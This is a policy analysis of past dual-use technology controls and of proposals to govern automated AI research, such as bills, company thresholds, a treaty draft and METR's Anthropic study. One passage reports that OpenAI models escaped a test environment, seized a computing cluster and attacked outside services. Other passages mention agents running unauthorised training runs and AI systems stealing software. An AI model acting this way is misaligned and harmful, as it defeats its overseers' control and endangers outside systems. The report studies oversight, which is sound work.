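A control can prevent a harm, delay it, make it more expensive or make it easier to notice. Clear cases of prevention are rare. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant and never built a bomb, but its alliance with the United States was a large part of the reason. The evidence for delay is better. The Dutch refusal to export extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines has held back China's chipmakers for years, and the supplier shutdown of 1995 disrupted the American methamphetamine market for months.

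Controls that delay a program or make it visible help only if someone uses the time or the information. Other governments had early warning of North Korea's latest enrichment plant, for example, but did not stop it.

### Why success is hard to prove

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and old forecasts are a poor substitute. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it had the physical ability (quoted by Robichaud in Asterisk). About two dozen countries now have some of that ability but no bomb.

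Failures are also easier to see than successes. A failed control may lead to a nuclear test or a smuggled chip, while a successful one may only lead somebody not to attempt a purchase. But some failures stay hidden, which can make a control look successful. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme came to light only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

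Iraq was the opposite case. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, write that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that it was pursuing such weapons. Iraq had hidden so much in the past that the lack of evidence did not reassure them.

Governments also aim their controls at those who most want the technology, which makes the controls look less effective than they are. Suppose ten countries want a bomb and each has an 80% chance of building one, while ten others have no interest. If suppliers restrict sales only to the first group and halve its members' chances, about four of those countries will build a bomb instead of eight. None of the unrestricted countries will build one, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the restrictions appear to cause proliferation.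 Treaties, by contrast, look more effective than they are, because a country that doesn't want a weapon gives up little by signing.

Writing more about the same events does not solve these problems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss the same few episodes and institutions, especially the Baruch Plan and the IAEA, so they amount to far fewer than 43 independent tests. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful as a source of concepts, as a warning against approaches that are unlikely to work, and as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear controls, but they don't show that similar controls would work for another technology.

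### Eight conditions

The precedents suggest that a control is more likely to succeed when:

- the dangerous activity requires a scarce input
- few suppliers provide the input, and they agree to restrict it
- the know-how is slow to copy
- the control has a backstop for substitutes
- dangerous use looks different from ordinary use
- outsiders can observe the activity
- there is enough time to act between the warning and the harm
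- people or countries that accept the limits get something in return.

A government can withhold a scarce input, but the control is harder to maintain with many suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of breaking the control in a given year, the chance that all of them comply that year is 95% with one supplier, about 60% with ten, and 13% with 40.

Suppliers also need a way to make decisions when they disagree. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has obstructed updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, leading other governments to impose controls outside the group. The group has no formal way to expel a member.

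How long a control lasts depends on how quickly people can copy the know-how or find a substitute. Methamphetamine producers changed recipes within a couple of years, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been stuck at about 7 nanometres for much longer. A legal ban based on purpose, such as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers substitutes but doesn't make them hard to obtain.

The time between warning and harm must be long enough for both detection and a political response. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but they depend on governments to impose sanctions or use force. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia's vetoes at the Council protected Syria.

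Benefits to members matter most when a control relies on governments' consent. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW with peaceful chemistry, which gives governments a reason to join and let inspectors in. But this help can also spread dangerous abilities, as Atoms for Peace did.

### Telling uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers a theory of why governments can agree to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. It begins with how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on how the technology looks, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. All four make military enrichment hard to distinguish from civilian enrichment.

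They also consider integration, meaning how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can reveal many unrelated secrets. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones might learn how the country makes its other military drones, as well as valuable commercial ones. Combining the two factors gives four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
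|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited or no inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons and military drones |

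The theory helps explain why governments accepted nuclear inspections. Inspectors need to get inside an enrichment plant to know what it is doing, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, dividing their histories into 29 episodes. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. They already knew how the negotiations had ended when they scored the technologies, but they used written criteria to keep the scoring consistent.

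Ballistic missiles are the most useful test because the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on them. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had become larger. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

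Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better monitoring from outside. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence reports from the time emphasised how different the rockets had become. Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different policies. A government could invest in better surveillance or persuade its rivals to make permitted activities look different from forbidden ones.

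An agreement can also create a clear difference between civil and military nuclear programmes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a sharp line between the two, whereas Vaynman and Volpe consider them hard to distinguish. Which view is right depends partly on what a country has promised. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment, so any enrichment plant there would break its promise, whatever the plant was for. In a country that may enrich, inspectors have to check how much uranium the country has and how highly enriched it is.

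Vaynman and Volpe's theory leaves out components and means of production, such as microprocessors and industrial manufacturing techniques, which is an important gap when it is applied to enabling technologies. They expect most of these to be widely used and hard to distinguish, and say that no international agreement limits them. CoCom did restrict exports of such goods, but without the consent of the countries it targeted. Suppliers who refuse every sale to a country don't need to know what each buyer intends, but they also deny the goods to innocent buyers.

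### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman study the problem of inspection with a model of two states. One could arm in secret, and the other rewards it for holding back. If we ignore the difference between present and future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat when:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the second state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The term in square brackets is the total chance that the second state finds out, under the model's assumption that a successful effort becomes known at once.

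Suppose p is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If monitoring detects half of unfinished efforts, the cheater can expect to lose 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so the deal holds. If the weapon becomes more valuable and G rises to 80, cheating is worth 7, and monitoring has to detect at least 67% of unfinished efforts for the deal to hold.

But stricter monitoring may also reveal how to attack the inspected state. Suppose that above a detection rate of 60%, the second state would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Preventing cheating requires a detection rate of at least 67%, so no level of monitoring will work.

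Iraq obstructed inspections even after it suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Governments did limit large warships, which intelligence services could monitor without inspections.

Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 because a cheater could still hide work in undeclared facilities. The United States also worried that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information.

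Coe and Vaynman also give one of the best arguments for controlling an enabling technology instead of the final step. Inspectors would enforce a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants that work slowly, but to enforce a ban on turning the material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for small, quick work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Monitoring the earlier step is easier and reveals fewer secrets. This advantage disappears if the earlier step is small, fast or spread across the economy.

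### Comparing the controls

The precedents differ widely on the four conditions that concern supply and substitutes.

| Control | Scarce input | Few suppliers who agree | Slow to copy | Backstop for substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment and reprocessing | Yes: fissile material | Partly: the Khan network got around them | Partly: often takes years | Yes: covers uranium and plutonium |
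| Machine tools under CoCom | Partly: useful for quiet propellers | No: companies in several member countries sold them | Unclear: estimates vary widely | No: better engines and hull coatings also helped |
| EUV machines | Yes, for the most advanced chips | Yes: one company | Yes: probably over a decade | Partly: some older machines remain legal |
| Secret know-how | Partly: others may rediscover it | Partly: while few people know it | Partly: skills are slow, files are fast | Rarely: others may publish the same idea |
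| Gun kits | No: people can steal or print guns | Yes: companies that the law can reach | No: kits replace skill | No: the federal rule omits home printing |
| Gun files | No: copying is free | No: anyone can upload them | No: copying is instant | Not yet: printer rules are pending |
| Risky pathogen research | Partly: public grants | No: other funders set their own rules | Partly: takes a skilled laboratory | Partly: covers any pathogen but not all private work |
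| Drug precursors | Briefly: until recipes change | Sometimes: two key suppliers in 1995 | No: recipes spread | Rarely: most lists name known chemicals |
| Chemical-weapon precursors | Partly: chlorine attacks need none | Partly: 42 countries and the EU | Partly: easier for governments | Yes: a ban based on purpose |
| Bank leverage | No: borrowing only amplifies losses | Partly: banks, but not all lenders | No: new contracts are easy to write | Partly: some funds now face limits |

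The remaining conditions concern information, timing and consent.

| Control | Dangerous use looks different | Outsiders can observe | Time to act | Benefit for accepting limits | Best-supported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment and reprocessing | Partly: if a deal caps or bans it | Partly: declared plants | Varies: from a year to a week in Iran | Yes: nuclear trade | Slower, more visible programmes |
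| Machine tools under CoCom | No: they have many uses | No: buyers could hide the real use | No: the sales surfaced years later | No | At most a delay |
| EUV machines | No: advanced chips have many uses | Yes: machines need servicing | Yes: years | No | A long delay |
| Secret know-how | No: the same knowledge serves both | Rarely: conversations leave no record | Partly: years for centrifuges | Partly: licensed access | Delay while few people knew |
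| Gun kits | No: hobbyists buy the same kits | Partly: sellers advertise | No: one kit took 20 minutes to assemble | Partly: licensed sellers can trade | Probably fewer untraceable guns |
| Gun files | No: people can study or print them | No: they sit on private computers | Little: a user can print at home | No | No clear effect |
| Risky pathogen research | No: the same work may help vaccines | Partly: scientists report on themselves | Little: an infection may go unnoticed | Yes: research grants | Some experiments stopped, effect on pandemics unknown |
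| Drug precursors | No: cold medicines contain them | Partly: large shipments | Little: the harm is continuous | No: traffickers gain nothing | Large but usually brief disruptions |
| Chemical-weapon precursors | Partly: quantities can reveal purpose | Partly: declared plants | Little: chlorine is ready to use | Yes: help with peaceful chemistry | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria cheated |
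| Bank leverage | Not needed: the cap covers all uses | Mostly: audited accounts | Less important: capital absorbs surprises | Yes: public guarantees | Sturdier banks, slower household credit growth |

A control can work without meeting all eight conditions. The restriction on EUV machines has caused a long delay even though the machines have many ordinary uses and China gets nothing for accepting the limit. Only one company makes them and they are very hard to copy, so the Dutch government did not need China's consent.

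The Chemical Weapons Convention depends much more on consent. Many countries can make chemical weapons, so its inspectors rely on governments to declare what they have and grant access. Controls that neither restrict supply tightly nor get much cooperation from users, such as those on gun files, have achieved the least.

Leverage limits can work without a scarce input because they only have to reduce the damage.

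These scores are rough judgements. Anyone who scores past controls already knows how they turned out, and ten cases are too few to show how much each of eight conditions matters. The cases also overlap, since the control on centrifuge designs was part of the effort to control enrichment.

### Cases that do not fit

Some controls succeeded mainly for political reasons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, so controls on enrichment were irrelevant. According to Asterisk, they gave the weapons up in return for economic and security assistance. In a treaty that opened for signature in 1967, Latin American and Caribbean countries promised one another not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all 33 eventually signed. Such promises reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started an arms race.

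The Non-Proliferation Treaty also needed favourable political conditions. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty was weak at first, and governments took about three decades to strengthen its inspections. A control can therefore start before all the conditions are in place, as long as they are in place before the danger arrives.

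Controls can also weaken when the technical conditions are good. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which both countries knew how to count and inspect. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other as well as before.

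Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to discuss how to enforce one. How much a government wants the weapon also matters. Export controls may be enough to stop a government with only a mild interest in a bomb, but one that thinks its survival depends on having a bomb will keep looking for another way to get it.

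When too many of the conditions are missing, governments can restrict behaviour instead of technology. Klyman and Piliero recommend this for AI and cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships without limiting the ships themselves. Vaynman and Volpe, who expect AI to fall into the dead zone, also suggest focusing on behaviour, but acknowledge that other states can then respond only after a violation has done damage. That may be acceptable for a near-collision at sea, but much less so for a pandemic or a nuclear explosion.

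## What could be controlled in AI research automation, and who proposes it?

A company that automates its AI research needs chips, a trained model that can do the work, knowledge of how to build a better one, and AI agents with permission to act on its systems. A government could regulate any of these. It could also require a minimum level of human involvement or limit the speed of progress.

| Object of control | What a rule could forbid or require | What somebody would have to count |
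|---|---|---|
| Compute | Forbid training runs above a certain size, or require approval | Computing operations, or chips in one place |
| Weights of models able to do research | Require strong security, or forbid transfers | Copies, and how well the model does research |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Forbid work on certain methods, or its publication | Projects and papers |
| Research agents | Require approval before an agent starts a training run, or cap how many work at once | Agents, their permissions and the compute they use |
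| Human share of decisions | Require people to choose or approve experiments | Work that no person reviewed |
| Pace of improvement | Require a slowdown once progress passes a set speed | Change in test results over time |

Training compute is the easiest of these to express as a number. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. But a limit on the size of training runs doesn't cover the computation research agents use, because they run models that have already been trained.

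Rules on agents would cover automated AI research more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Tighter permissions for agents are meant to prevent such incidents, regardless of model size.

The human share of decisions is harder to define. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, as Clymer and colleagues recount. Nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval, and a researcher might satisfy a badly written rule by clicking "approve" on hundreds of experiments a day without understanding any of them.

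A speed limit on AI progress would require an agreed way to measure that speed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A regulator using Anthropic's tests might order a slowdown that one using Epoch AI's tests would see no reason for.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

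The leading developers have written policies on when their own models would need stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions of these policies defined the danger of automated research differently.

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" level for a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, or a sustained speed-up that fits a generation of progress into a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
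- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that substantially speeds up progress and another for AI that can replace any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same money.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress.

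Reaching a level commits the company to measures such as better security. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 definitions illustrate how a threshold can work but may not match what any company promises today.

These policies resemble the American rules on pathogen research, under which scientists and their universities judge their own work first. AI companies likewise assess their own models, which they know best, and have a commercial interest in the result. But a university that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants, whereas a company can change its own policy.

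Clymer and colleagues suggest a test based on productivity. AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering, they say, if taking away its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By that point, they want developers to have two safeguards:

- Staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe, even where AI does the work.
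- The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

Two more should be ready before AI can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training:

- Developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally.
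- Their security should be able to stop both outside attackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

The list came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper has authors at Chinese universities and Western research groups. The paper calls the two thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The recommendations are not binding, though governments could fairly easily make the last two law. The first would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to judge how well a company's staff understand their own work.

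### Making companies report

Most laws on AI apply when a company releases a product, so they may not cover a model that the company uses only for its own research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is an exception. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their internal-use assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't limit how much research a company may automate.

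The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. But its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The developer of an unreleased model that does research may therefore avoid most of these duties.

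The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the bill in the US Congress that deals most directly with automated research. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates advanced models, would track how well AI can do AI research. CAISI could also ask companies how much work they complete without human review and how they estimate this, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Companies could decline to take part in the evaluations, which makes the bill easier to accept but would let a company withhold worrying figures.

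The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about dangerous discoveries, including evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

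The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, goes further by adding outside audits. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, explains that the government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if a reviewer's work proved unreliable. Bank regulators rely on similar audits, but auditors of AI companies have no settled equivalent of accounting rules to apply.

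The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover automated research inside a company, but only once the risk was imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier.

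### Inspectors inside the companies

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban AI that can improve itself and change its own objectives without human input, at least until the government has safeguards in place. A new agency would write and enforce the rules, and independent auditors who report to it would work inside every leading AI company. Developers who disable safeguards or logs, or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, could face criminal charges, Common Dreams reported in September.

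Embedded auditors resemble the IAEA inspectors who visited Iran's enrichment plants almost daily. Someone who is always present can notice changes between formal reports and talk to the people doing the work. Companies would have to trust the auditors with their most valuable secrets, a problem that has also made governments resist arms inspections.

According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna says companies can't yet build the systems he wants to ban. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since none of the work it measured had reached full autonomy. A ban imposed before anyone has the capability would disrupt little existing business. But the agency would have to decide whether a model could improve itself before anyone has let it try, much as reviewers of pathogen research have to predict an experiment's result. Khanna also wants a treaty with China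 that bans the same systems and provides for monitoring of the leading laboratories.

### A pause, then licences

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. The ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year.

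During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy one that was not yet public, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system.

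The sequence resembles the one for risky flu research, where officials paused funding in 2014 and ended the pause three years later when they adopted a review framework. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors compare the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also use export controls and international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

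How far the bill would restrict automated research depends on a list of warning signs, and accounts of that list differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to modify their own functions. Stan describes that ability as something for the department to watch for. Crowell & Moring include the ability to accelerate AI research in the definition of superintelligence itself. Read literally, that definition could cover coding agents that AI companies already use every day. In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said he wants to stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans", but an AI would have to do much more to replace researchers than to help them.

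Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed another licensing system, modelled on the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and reapproval every ten years. Her framework doesn't single out automated research or define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

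### Moving resources instead of stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Their letter did not define pacing. IFP proposes that experts first specify which automated research is likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would then have an incentive to move staff and chips from that research to safer work.

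Suppose a company's models began making several months' worth of progress in hacking every week. Under this plan, the company might use some of its research chips to serve customers, or have its agents find and fix weaknesses in other people's software. It would keep its chips and staff, and could return to the restricted research once defences had improved.

The limit would be closer to a bank's capital buffer than to a ban, because it would tighten only when danger rose and would leave ordinary business alone. IFP argues that AI could still advance much faster than it does today if research were paced. It also fears that, without such pacing, a serious accident would lead the public to demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

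IFP's plan leaves the thresholds to later analysis and has not settled whether the government should influence where the resources go. For now, it recommends preparations that would be useful even if automated research turns out to be safe. These include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a model data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips are doing.

### Agreements between rivals

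The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

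The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, which would put both over the treaty's limit but under the bill's.

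Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed perform about 7 × 10^20 a day. A group of unmonitored chips this small could therefore break the approval rule, which applies from 10^22 operations, in roughly two weeks, but would need four years to reach the 10^24 operations of a forbidden training run.

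Better algorithms would gradually get more out of the permitted compute, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as technical monitoring. The draft uses the deemed-export rule and the biologists' agreement at Asilomar as precedents. Both are much narrower than the proposed restrictions, since the rule exempts most university science and the biologists resumed nearly all their work within a few years.

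Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They defend the plan by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Readers who think the danger is far lower therefore have little reason to accept those losses.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage a country that races alone towards superintelligence, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and count fast, automated AI research among the projects most likely to provoke an attack. They would also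 track AI chips much as governments track fissile material. Their plan needs less trust than a treaty does, but each side would have to recognise a dangerous project in time and avoid starting a war over a harmless one.

| Type | Proposal | Who would enforce it | Closest precedent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Company policies | The company itself | Universities reviewing their own pathogen research | In use |
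| Threshold | IFP's pacing plan | Undecided | Bank capital buffers | Policy paper |
| Disclosure | California's law | State attorney general | Bank reporting | In force |
| Disclosure and audit | FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and licensed reviewers | Bank audits | Sponsor is rewriting it |
| Embedded inspector and ban | Khanna's bill | A new agency and the courts | Nuclear inspectors | Announced |
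| Ban, pause and licence | Sanders-Casar bill | A new department and the courts | Flu research pause and nuclear law | In committee |
| Ban | Draft treaty | The United States, China and their partners | Nuclear inspections, deemed exports and Asilomar | Draft |
| Deterrence | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival governments | Nuclear deterrence | Policy paper |

### Supporters, opponents and the new Congress

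Disclosure and audits have the broadest support. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates favoured them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The main dispute is over state laws. The FRONTIER Act came from a June draft that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies develop AI models. Two technology industry associations supported the draft. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, were among those who challenged the override (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

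The Sanders-Casar bill divides even people who worry about the same dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He supports the incident-reporting bill.

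Critics of a pause say it would help China. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause, which is why they want a treaty. Casar answers that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. His bill would have the new department and the State Department seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them.

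President Trump opposes nearly all of this. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, The Standard reports. The administration instead has a voluntary system of reviews before release. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also prefers voluntary safeguards.

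The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Casar's House bill and Sanders's Senate bill were still in committee when The Standard reported on them that month. Bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. As of mid-November, Khanna had announced his bill but not introduced it, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

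The FRONTIER Act has changed most since the vote. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She would probably still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats will have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Disclosure has a better chance than a ban because some Republicans already support it. Republicans co-sponsored the monitoring bill and wrote the incident-reporting bill. California's law stays in force unless Congress passes a law that overrides it.

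## How does AI research automation compare with the controlled technologies?

Most proposals for limiting automated AI research borrow from older controls, such as nuclear inspections and bank capital rules. Those controls worked best when several of eight conditions held, including a scarce input, slow copying, enough time to act on a warning, and activity that outsiders could observe. Anthropic tested the last condition in 2026 by letting the evaluation non-profit METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

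### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

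The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

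METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, without that help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

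The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) also reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work.

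Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

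Some critics thought the published study lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, both speaking for themselves. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, as Ball is also at OpenAI, but any reader of the public version can see that the evidence is missing.

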